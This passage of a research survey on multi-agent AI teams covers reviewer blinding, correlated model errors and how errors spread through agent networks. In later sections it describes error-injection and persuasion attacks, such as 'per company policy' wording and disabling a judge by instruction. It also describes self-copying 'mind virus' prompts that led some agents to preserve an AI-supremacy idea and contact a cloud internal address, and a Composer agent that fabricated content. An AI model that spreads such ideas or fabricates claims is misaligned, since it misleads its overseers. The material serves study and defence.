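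The specification came in four versions, each less detailed than the one before. The middle columns show the average share of tests passed, and the last column shows the number of tasks in which the combined code passed at least half of its tests.

| Specification | One agent | Two agents | Two agents passed at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 33 of 51 |
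| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 23 of 51 |
| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 16 of 51 |
| Method signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 8 of 51 |

Fuller specifications helped the pair a great deal, but they helped the single agent about as much, so the gap between the two stayed at around 30 points in every version. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 26 to 39 points. A good handoff document did not make up for the lack of a channel, at least under these conditions.

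Part of the gap arose because only the single agent saw the constructor. In a follow-up on 50 tasks, showing the constructor to the pair raised their average from 41.2% to 56.6%, while a single agent that saw it scored 72.3%. Chacón Sartori attributes the remaining 16 points to the difficulty of working independently and argues that the opposing instructions did not create the gap. But the two agents still had those instructions in the follow-up, so it can't rule them out as the cause.

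The division of work also made the task unusually hard. Parnas recommended putting a data structure in the same module as all the procedures that read or change it. Giving the agents alternate methods of a class does the opposite, since both agents depend on data whose form neither controls. The results thus show how much a badly placed boundary can reduce performance. The reduction might be much smaller if each agent wrote a whole class, with a documented interface between the classes.

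A further experiment tested whether a third agent could fix the failure by merging code that two agents had written from method signatures alone. When the third agent also had only the signatures, the merged code passed 52.7% of its tests. When it had the full specification, the merged code passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent's 88.3%. Chacón Sartori concludes that the specification is enough to recover from the failure. However, an agent with the full specification could have rewritten most of the class itself, so the gain may come from letting one agent see everything.

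An automatic checker that compared the structure of the two agents' code, without using a model, gave an overseer some warning of failures. When the agents had only signatures, it flagged 29 of the 43 tasks in which the combined code failed more than half of its tests, and raised one false alarm. When they had full descriptions and examples, it flagged 10 of 18 such tasks and raised 13 false alarms. Passing the checker's reports to the merging agent made no difference to the score when that agent had only signatures, and lowered it by 6.6 points when the agent had the full specification.

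### Swarms that built a game

Anthropic's research on emerging multiagent systems, published in August 2026, included a test in which the agents could communicate freely. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five Claude models and three prompts. In the first prompt, they told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, they specified the teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In the third, they made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

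The prompts made little difference, and the games were bad under all three. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling interfaces, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' poor taste. The CEO prompt changed who was supposed to give orders, but like the other two it left the forum and repository open to everyone, so its small effect is weak evidence of what restricting information would do.

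The models differed much more in how they combined their work. With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. The share they merged fell steeply as the teams grew. Newer models merged most of their pull requests.

To find out how the newer models managed this, the researchers measured code sharing. If p_f is the share of file f that an agent wrote, the agent's score is

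Σ p_f(1 − p_f) / Σ p_f,

where the sums run over all the files it worked on. An agent that wrote all of one file and a quarter of another scores 0.15. An agent that never touches anyone else's files scores zero, and one that makes small contributions to many shared files scores close to one.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Nobody had imposed this separation, since the agents could read and edit everything. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of merging with relatively high code sharing, although sharing scores were low for every model. When each file has one main author, an overseer can easily tell which agent is responsible for it. But a merge shows only that a change was accepted into the repository, and a file with a single author may still depend on many other files.

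### What a direct test would require

Neither Chacón Sartori nor Anthropic tested Conway's law directly, because neither compared a team's pattern of communication with the pattern of dependencies in its product. A researcher could make that comparison for a team of agents, since the harness log shows which agents exchanged messages and a program can extract which parts of the code call one another.

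A test of Conway's law among agents would need to compare the number of pairs that both exchanged messages and wrote connected code with the number expected by chance. Ten agents form 45 pairs. Suppose 30 pairs exchanged messages and nine pairs wrote connected code. Chance alone would produce six pairs that did both, on average, so finding six would not support the law. On a shared board, the messages would hardly distinguish one pair from another. To find out whether the channels cause the code's structure, researchers would have to run the same task several times and close different channels each time.

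The assumption that parts seldom fit together unless their designers communicate also needs testing, because copies of one model may make compatible choices without communicating. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Such agreement causes trouble when several agents pick the same job, but it could help when two agents have to guess the same data format. *The Specification Gap* gave its agents opposing instructions, which worked against such agreement. A test with two identically instructed agents would show how much of the coordination among copies depends on being able to communicate.

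## Reviewers who are given different information

A reviewer may miss a mistake because it has already read the author's reasons for making it. Suppose the coding team's refund worker assumes that the bank rounds half a cent up, and says so in its notes. A reviewer that starts with the notes may confirm that the code rounds up and approve it. A reviewer that has only the code and the requirements is more likely to ask where the rule came from. But if that reviewer is a copy of the same model as the worker, it may make the same assumption without noticing. In that case, only a reviewer with the bank's documentation would catch the error.

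A designer can hide the author's identity from a reviewer, as journals do, or hide the author's reasoning and sources. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites evidence for both. In one experiment, 14 open models often left errors in their own output but fixed the same errors when the text seemed to come from elsewhere. In another, removing names from a debate between agents cut one model's score on a measure of identity bias from 0.608 to 0.024.

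### Approval in series and in parallel

The value of a second reviewer depends on how the team combines the two verdicts. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied organizations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, approval from any one decision-maker is enough. Let p be the probability that a reviewer passes a given kind of draft. For two independent reviewers, their earlier paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), gives the probability of acceptance as

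p² if both must approve (approval in series), and

p(2 − p) if either can approve (approval in parallel).

Suppose two reviewers judge drafts independently, and each passes 20% of bad drafts and 90% of good ones. Requiring both approvals lets through 4% of bad drafts and 81% of good ones. Accepting either approval lets through 36% of bad drafts and 99% of good ones.

If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, a second approval is weaker evidence that a draft is good. Suppose each reviewer approves a given kind of draft with probability p, and their verdicts on drafts of that kind have a correlation of ρ. The probability that both approve is then p² + ρp(1 − p). For bad drafts, with p = 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, compared with 4% for independent reviewers.

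| Rule | Bad drafts accepted (independent) | Good drafts accepted (independent) | Bad drafts accepted (correlation 0.5) | Good drafts accepted (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 81% | 12% | 85.5% |
| Either can approve | 36% | 99% | 28% | 94.5% |

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If half of all drafts are good, requiring both approvals is better whenever the harm from accepting a bad draft exceeds about 56% of the value of a good one (0.18/0.32). This calculation treats rejection as final, but an agent team usually sends a rejected draft back for revision, so rejecting a good draft may only delay it. Revision also gives bad drafts more chances to be accepted. If an author keeps resubmitting a bad draft with cosmetic changes, and two independent reviewers judge it afresh each time,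 its chance of acceptance grows from 4% in one round to 18% over five.

### Results from the Perseverance Composition Engine

The document-writing team built by Waites uses approval in series. An agent called the Composer writes a draft, and the Corroborator, which can read the sources, labels it either substantiated or fabricated. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. A draft that passes goes to the Critic, which can't read the sources. The Critic gives it a score from 0 to 100, meant as the likelihood that a reputable journal would accept it. Drafts that score below 85 go back to the Composer with comments.

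Although the Critic's tools let it retrieve the Corroborator's reports, Waites's appendix limits it to the draft and the task specification.

The 4% figure does not apply to this team, because the two reviewers look for different faults. The Critic can't compare a claim with its source, so only the Corroborator is likely to catch an invented fact in a well-written draft. If the Corroborator misses 20% of such drafts, the Critic may pass nearly all of those. Giving the reviewers different information makes them less likely to share mistakes, but it can also leave each kind of fault to a single reviewer. It does help the overseer, who can see from the record whether a draft failed on its evidence or its argument.

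Waites ran 474 projects. Of these, 327 finished, 86 failed, 60 were aborted by users or the system, and one was still running at the time of the analysis. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and labelled 381 (52%) fabricated. Of the 167 projects with verdicts, 94 had some documents labelled fabricated and others not, as one would expect if early drafts failed and later ones passed. In 98 projects with a full set of Critic scores, the score rose by an average of 24.9 points (79%) between the first draft and the last. Projects took 4.3 rounds on average, and a finished project cost $0.29.

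In one project, the Composer had to summarize the themes of a literature review, but its only source was the transcript of a partly failed search, which contained titles, authors' names and snippets. It could not do the task honestly, and it took five rounds to write a refusal that the Critic rated highly.

| Round | What the Composer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | Corroborator rejected it as fabricated |
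| 2 | Pointed out that the source did not fit the task and asked for clarification | Corroborator rejected it, with no document to check |
| 3 | Listed the titles and authors as a bibliography | Substantiated, but the Critic gave it 28 |
| 4 | Refused to invent a synthesis and offered four alternatives | Critic gave it 85 |
| 5 | Developed the refusal and added ways to prevent such tasks | Critic gave it 92 |

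#### What the figures can support

If half of the drafts were bad, a perfect reviewer and one that tossed a coin would both reject about half of them, so the near-even split between verdicts doesn't establish the genuine quality control that Waites takes it to show. Nobody checked the verdicts against an independent standard, so the 52% is not an accuracy rate. Nor is it the share of drafts that contained falsehoods, because the label "fabricated" also covers true claims that the supplied documents don't support. The Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features, and Waites explains that these rejections were right even where the features existed, because the documentation did not describe them.

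The gains in score have a similar weakness, because the Critic assigns the scores. The Composer reads the Critic's comments and revises until the score reaches the threshold, so scores would tend to rise even if the Composer were only learning what the Critic scores highly. The relative figure also gives great weight to projects with low starting scores, such as the refusal case, where the rise from 28 to 92 is a gain of 229%.

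Waites says that nobody had instructed the individual agent to refuse or given it an incentive to do so. Yet the Composer's prompt explicitly forbade fabrication, and the Critic's scores rewarded refusal over the bibliography. The system was also drafting Waites's paper at the time, so it had access to theories about how institutions encourage honest refusal. Waites acknowledges this problem and mentions an earlier case where an agent moved towards refusal without access to such theories.

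Even taken at face value, the case gives little support for blinding the Critic. The Corroborator was able to stop the fabrication because it had the sources. The Critic could not check whether the task was impossible, so it would have had to rely on the Corroborator's earlier check to tell a necessary refusal from a lazy one.

The evidence comes from the system itself, which analysed its own logs and drafted the paper from its code and from notes, under Waites's direction. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, users supervised the work throughout, and there was no comparison group. Waites proposes comparing the team with a single agent, and with a team whose agents are restricted only by written rules about what they may read. A more direct test of blinding would be to plant known mistakes in drafts and give the Critic the sources in half of the runs.

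### Models that make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.5 in the example above is not extreme for current models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared each of 130 models with models from other developers and also found that mistakes become more alike as capability rises.

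Newer studies express the same problem as a number of effective votes. If n reviewers have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to models that chose the better of two answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used models that judged whether one sentence follows from another.

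| Panel | Reviewers | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three frontier models in the second row were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would have. Hossain and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain the correlation among frontier models. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation on that dataset, though they measured difficulty by how well weaker models did.

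An overseer who sees several agents agree could therefore easily be too confident. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent reviewers with the same individual accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors are matters of interpretation. The pattern is similar for legal questions with an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

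Copies of one model may be even more alike. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance" and warns that when one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. For example, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, though a shared name isn't an error in itself. In another test, researchers asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

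According to Anthropic, agents differ only in the model, the software around it and the context. The context is the easiest of these for that software to change, so a designer might hope that giving copies of a model different information would make their mistakes less alike. Changing only the wording of their instructions is unlikely to be enough. In the main dataset used by Hossain and colleagues, models given the same style of prompt shared no more errors than models given different styles.

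### Blinded and unblinded reviewers compared

Song tested the simplest form of blinding, in which a model reviews its own text without seeing the conversation in which it wrote it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct.

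| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished text, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| The text and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically reliable. An earlier version of the paper reported that the blinded reviewer beat all the others, but Song later found that this was true only in the first of three runs. Song also excluded another run whose records could not be verified. The reviewers with the full conversation wrote in Korean and the others in English, which may have affected the scores. The results support using a new session for a second review, but they don't show that a blinded review is better than a single unblinded one. Even the blinded reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors.

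Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, ran a larger comparison in which a separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work of seven coding models. The reviewer always had the task and the coding model's changes, and could run its own tests. In some conditions it also had the coding model's trajectory, the full record of what that model had done. The researchers also varied whether the reviewer worked from the task's requirements alone or also checked the coding model's claims. The figures are the percentage points that review added to the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven models.

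| Benchmark and basis of the review | Trajectory hidden | Trajectory shown |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, requirements alone | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| Terminal-Bench, requirements and claims | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, requirements alone | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, requirements and claims | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Hiding the trajectory made the review less useful on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in real software projects, the effect depended on how the reviewer worked. Each benchmark contributed only about 30 tasks, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. On a third set, 18 visual and interactive tasks such as games, human raters compared the reviewed products with unreviewed ones. They favoured the reviewed products by 21.2 points when the trajectory was hidden and by 13.2 when it was shown. But when the reviewer had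 to look at the rendered product, the margins were 23.8 and 21.6, so most of the disadvantage of seeing the trajectory disappeared.

Reading the trajectory also raised the reviewer's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer only the task and the changes by default, and cost is a better reason for doing so than accuracy.

#### A fresh copy or a different model

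*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the reviewer's information the same and changed the model. The reviewer read a programming problem and a draft solution, but not the author's reasoning, and wrote the final program without running any code. The table shows the share of the 116 problems that were solved.

| Author | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
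|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

A new copy of GPT-5.5 improved GPT-5.5's drafts by 13 points, while Claude improved them by 18. If the copy had ignored the draft and solved the problem from scratch, it would probably have scored about 72% again, so reading the draft with a fresh context seems to have helped. Giving the reviewer different information achieved much of what using a different model did. For Claude's drafts, a new copy of Claude made no difference on balance, and GPT-5.5 did harm by replacing working programs with faulty ones. The reviewer's ability seems to matter more than whether it differs from the author.

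A reviewer that doesn't know who wrote a program can still judge it poorly. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs without knowing who wrote them. Half of the programs failed hidden tests, although the agents that wrote them had submitted them as finished. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The agents that wrote the programs had already missed these faults, so the faults were probably harder to find than most.

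Some developers have responded by narrowing the reviewer's task. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on its own agent team, also says that a reviewer that inherits the author's trajectory adopts the author's assumptions too easily. But a reviewer that solves the whole problem again from scratch can introduce a second set of errors, so Apodex gives its reviewer one claim, the evidence for that claim and the relevant requirement. The Critic in Waites's team gets the claim and the requirement but not the evidence.

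Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest that reviewers also need evidence that the author did not have. In the refund example, a reviewer would benefit more from seeing the bank's documentation than from losing access to the worker's notes. When hidden tests rejected their work, agents fixed some of their mistakes after seeing only the message "verification failed". For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of that message.

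## How errors spread between agents and what stops them

Restricting the channels between agents can limit how far errors spread in two ways. Fewer agents read each message, and the designer can make messages go through a reviewer, which can stop a mistake only if it receives the mistake before other agents do. Most experiments on agent teams change both the number of readers and the position of the reviewer at once, so it helps to calculate the two effects separately first.

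### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The payments worker from the earlier example, on the ten-agent coding team, has a false belief about dates in the database. An agent that reads this claim adopts it 30% of the time and then repeats it to every other agent it can write to. A check, such as comparing the claim with the database's documentation, catches the error 60% of the time.

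On an open board, all nine colleagues read the worker's note, and on average 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 of them adopt the error in the first round. If each note must pass the check before it appears, the average falls to 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08.

Suppose the tree has a check on every message going up but none on messages going down. The group lead adopts the error with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. It may then pass the error down to the group's other worker (0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036) or up through another check to the lead (0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014). The lead may pass it to the other two groups, which adds another 0.014 expected adoptions. The expected total is about 0.18.

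The lead's own errors are not checked on the way down. On average, 0.9 group leads (3 × 0.3) and 0.54 workers (6 × 0.3²) believe each one, for a total of 1.44 agents.

| Where the error starts | Adoptions without checks | Adoptions with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent, open board (first round only) | 2.70 | 1.08 |
| Worker, tree | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Group lead, tree | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Lead, tree | 1.44 | 1.44 |

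The tree does more than the check to contain a worker's error, and using both contains it best. But in the same tree, an error by the lead reaches eight times as many agents as an error by a worker. Checking downward messages as well would reduce the lead's figure to 0.45.

The calculation assumes that each check works independently, which is doubtful when copies of one model do the checking, because they tend to make the same mistakes. But most of the protection comes from the first junction, so even if the lead's check missed everything that the group lead's check had missed, the figure for a worker's error would rise only from 0.18 to 0.23.

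### Repeated exposure

Agents may also hear an error several times. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled this with an equation from the study of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the error in round t. Then

s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β s_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. Here β is the chance that one exposure leads to adoption, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. With β = 0.3, an agent that hears the error from three colleagues in one round adopts it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

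While few agents hold the error, it tends to spread if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of channels, which measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. For the ten coding agents, ρ is 9 if everyone can write to everyone and √5, or about 2.2, in the tree. With β = 0.3, the error would fade in the tree if agents dropped it more than 67% of the time. In the fully connected team it would spread for any δ, because βρ is 2.7 and δ can't exceed 1.

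When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real teams, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error they had adopted. At such rates, a tree would slow an error but not stop it.

The fitted values of β also weaken the case for restriction. They were 0.92 in chains, 0.67 in stars and 0.37 in fully connected teams, perhaps because an agent with only one source has little choice but to believe it. If the ten-agent calculation uses 0.67 for the tree and 0.37 for the open board, 3.0 agents in the tree and 3.3 on the board come to believe a worker's unchecked error, so nearly all of the tree's advantage disappears. The comparison is rough because the values come from other teams and a tree isn't quite a star.

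To see how far an error spreads, Xie and colleagues edited the first agent's instructions in six agent frameworks to include a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer.

In the two frameworks with a central agent, LangGraph and CrewAI, an error planted in that agent reached 100% of the team. An error planted in a worker reached 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. These results agree with the worked example, but they don't separate the effect of visibility from that of authority, because the central agent can write to everyone and the workers are also supposed to follow it.

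### Comparisons of whole architectures

The most widely quoted figures on error spread come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. It used nine models and covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

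| Arrangement | Who can write to whom | Tasks solved | Trace-level error amplification | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Independent | Nobody; a final step joins the answers | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralized | Everyone to everyone | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralized | Lead to workers and back | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | As centralized, plus some links between workers | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |

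Kim and colleagues define amplification in two ways. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Trace-level amplification, which the table reports, estimates from the agents' token records how much extra work their coordination failures cause. The figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as the single agent. The single agent fails 53.4% of tasks, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often.

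The 17.2 figure also doesn't describe errors passing from one agent to another, because independent agents never read each other's work. Their errors reach the result because the final step joins the answers without comparing them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses this case and assumes that any uncaught error spoils the whole result. If four agents each make an error 10% of the time, the team fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, which is 3.4 times the failure rate of one agent. If a central agent catches 60% of errors, the team fails 15% of the time. The workers can't communicate with each other in either case, so the whole improvement comes from the central agent's check.

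The centralized and decentralized teams differ in their channels, who has authority and who checks the work, so the gap between 4.4 and 7.8 can't be attributed to visibility. The hybrid team is a better comparison for the centralized one, because it keeps the lead and adds links between workers. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% in the centralized team to 12.4% in the hybrid. The share of tasks solved hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Across all the teams, error amplification did not predict success after Kim and colleagues adjusted for other measures, such as efficiency (p = 0.66).

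#### Faulty agents

An older experiment seems to favour hierarchy. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six systems. They either rewrote its instructions so it would make subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation.

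Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 5.5% in hierarchical ones, though the paper's conclusion gives larger drops of 9.2% and 12.1% for the hierarchical systems. In one of the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, and a judge could compare their answers. In MetaGPT, one of the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. So the experiment compares teams with and without a second opinion at least as much as it compares patterns of communication.

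Huang and colleagues also tested faults in agents higher up the chain of command. MetaGPT scored 26.8 on a programming test with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Camel, a team of two, scored 29.3 when the agent that carries out instructions was faulty and 25.3 when the agent that gives them was. Faults in the higher-ranking agent did more harm in both teams, as in the worked example, but the differences are small.

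Later studies extend this experiment more than they replicate it, because they use newer models and a wider range of faults. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They measured the share of tasks that a system could still solve, out of those it had solved without faults.

No structure was best against every fault. When a fault made the plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT, whose agents work in a fixed sequence, kept as little as 44% of its successes. Table-Critic, in which a judge can send an answer back for correction, kept more than 89% under planning faults. But when a fault removed important information, MetaGPT kept more than 90%, because later agents could look up the missing information in a shared message pool. Camel has no such pool and kept about 67%. A shared pool can therefore help a team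 recover from an error as well as spread it. The three systems do different work (programming, questions about tables and online shopping), so some of these differences may come from the tasks.

One result does support visibility rules. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when the researchers duplicated messages, sent them in loops or delivered them to the wrong agents. The software removes duplicates and its subscriptions filter out misdirected messages, so no agent has to recognize the problem.

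### Changing only the channels

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of visibility alone. The paper defines a mind virus as an idea that leads agents that adopt it to spread it. It uses four kinds: concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people.

Six agents shared a programming project, and each had 30 turns. One agent's starting prompt gave it the idea and an urge to spread it, and that agent could only send direct messages. In one layout it could message all five others, and in the other it could message only one, which could message the rest. At the end, a judge model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly advocated the idea.

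Far fewer agents adopted the ideas in the second layout, mostly because the ideas failed to get past the agent in between. Both layouts had the same roles, tools and shared files, and the researchers added no check. However, another model had rewritten the prompts over many generations and kept the versions that spread best in the first layout, so the ideas were poorly suited to being passed on a second time.

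A further experiment suggests that ideas can adapt to narrow channels. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Most of the original ideas did badly. Papadopoulos and colleagues then bred new versions on chains of two meetings, and some of these survived ten meetings nearly intact, often because they included instructions to copy the text word for word. Others kept spreading while their content changed, and one text about the supremacy of AI became a proposal by idle agents to write monitoring scripts. An overseer who found the late version might not recognize where it came from.

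If an agent passes an idea on with probability p at each meeting, the idea spreads exponentially when infected agents meet more than about 1/p others. In the worked example p is 0.3, so they would have to meet more than three others. No agent in the ten-agent tree has more than three neighbours, but a note on the open board has nine readers.

Whether agents adopted the idea of AI supremacy also depended on the model. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Seriously harmful actions were rare even among agents that adopted it. In one of 20 trials with Gemini, agents sent commands to the cloud provider's internal address, but they more often wrote scripts to preserve the idea.

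#### An extra route for evidence

Adding a channel between agents can also limit the spread of an error. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs on web, office and programming tasks. Their sequential team passed work from a planner to a worker, then to a verifier and finally to an agent that made the decision. The flat team added a channel that took the worker's evidence directly to the last agent. In the hierarchical team, a supervisor assigned the task and judged the evidence.

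With faults, the flat team completed 53.0% of its tasks, the sequential team 3.3% and the hierarchical team 3.2%. The flat and sequential teams differ in only one channel, so comparing them separates the effect of visibility from that of authority well. Nearly all of the flat team's advantage appeared when the fault affected the worker's evidence on its way to the verifier or supervisor. In those cases, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher if the message was missing and about 42 points higher if its content was false.

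The size of the benefit is partly due to the experiment's design, because the extra channel always carried a copy from before the fault. If the worker had been wrong, both channels would have delivered the same mistake. The experiment therefore supports using a second channel to guard against damage in transit, perhaps including a group lead's careless summary, but not against a worker's false belief.

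Many of these faults would have been hard for an overseer to notice. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

### Changing only the check

Checking often fails in agent teams. Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST, 2025) lists 14 ways in which teams fail. According to *ToMAS* (2026), MAST is based on 1,642 annotated records from seven frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes its three groups of failures as problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and verification.

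*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents. It presents this as a result for its own agents, so the figure may not describe the original records. The category is broader than its name suggests, since it includes agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning (13.2% of all failures, the largest part) and agents that drift from the task (7.4%). Withholding information accounts for 0.8% of failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Missing or incorrect verification accounts for 17.3%. These figures count failures by type and don't measure how far an error spread.

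Checking can fail in both open and sequential teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast in which agents that criticized one another's work suppressed a minority view. In another forecast, the later agents in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

Several experiments add a check without closing any communication channels. Huang and colleagues gave a three-agent programming team an Inspector, an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before delivery. The team scored 76.2 without faults and 43.3 with a faulty programmer. Adding the Inspector raised the faulty team's score to 74.4, and also instructing every agent to challenge what it received raised it to 75.0. The team recovered nearly all of its lost performance, although the Inspector used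 extra computing.

Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate check into the software that carries the messages. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it confirmed earlier. It passes on claims that agree and returns those that conflict to the sender, with the evidence against them. The designer can have the software verify all the remaining claims, only those from influential agents, or none. If it verifies none, it labels them as uncertain and passes them on. The check kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. The software also records where each claim came from and which others depend on it, so an overseer can trace an error to its source even in a team with open channels.

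Such checks matter because a claim's wording can easily sway agents. In a chain built with LangChain, a bare false claim reached the final product in at most 3.3% of Xie and colleagues' runs. The same kind of claim with a phrase such as "per company policy" reached it in 85% to 97%. A team's topology is also not enough to predict how well it contains errors. The CrewAI and LangGraph teams had the same topology, with a central agent, but with this wording the attack succeeded in 32% to 52% of CrewAI runs and in all LangGraph runs.

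Instructions can create a check between agents or disable one. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them. Jia and colleagues told the judge in Table-Critic to trust the other agent's answers unconditionally, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system kept only 6% of its successes. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it kept 71%, because the judge often disobeyed the instruction and questioned the answers. The team's channels and roles had not changed, so a diagram of who can write to whom would not have shown that the check was disabled.

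#### A source that lies

Checking a claim also requires something to compare it with. Anthropic tested whether agents can detect a liar by comparing reports. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

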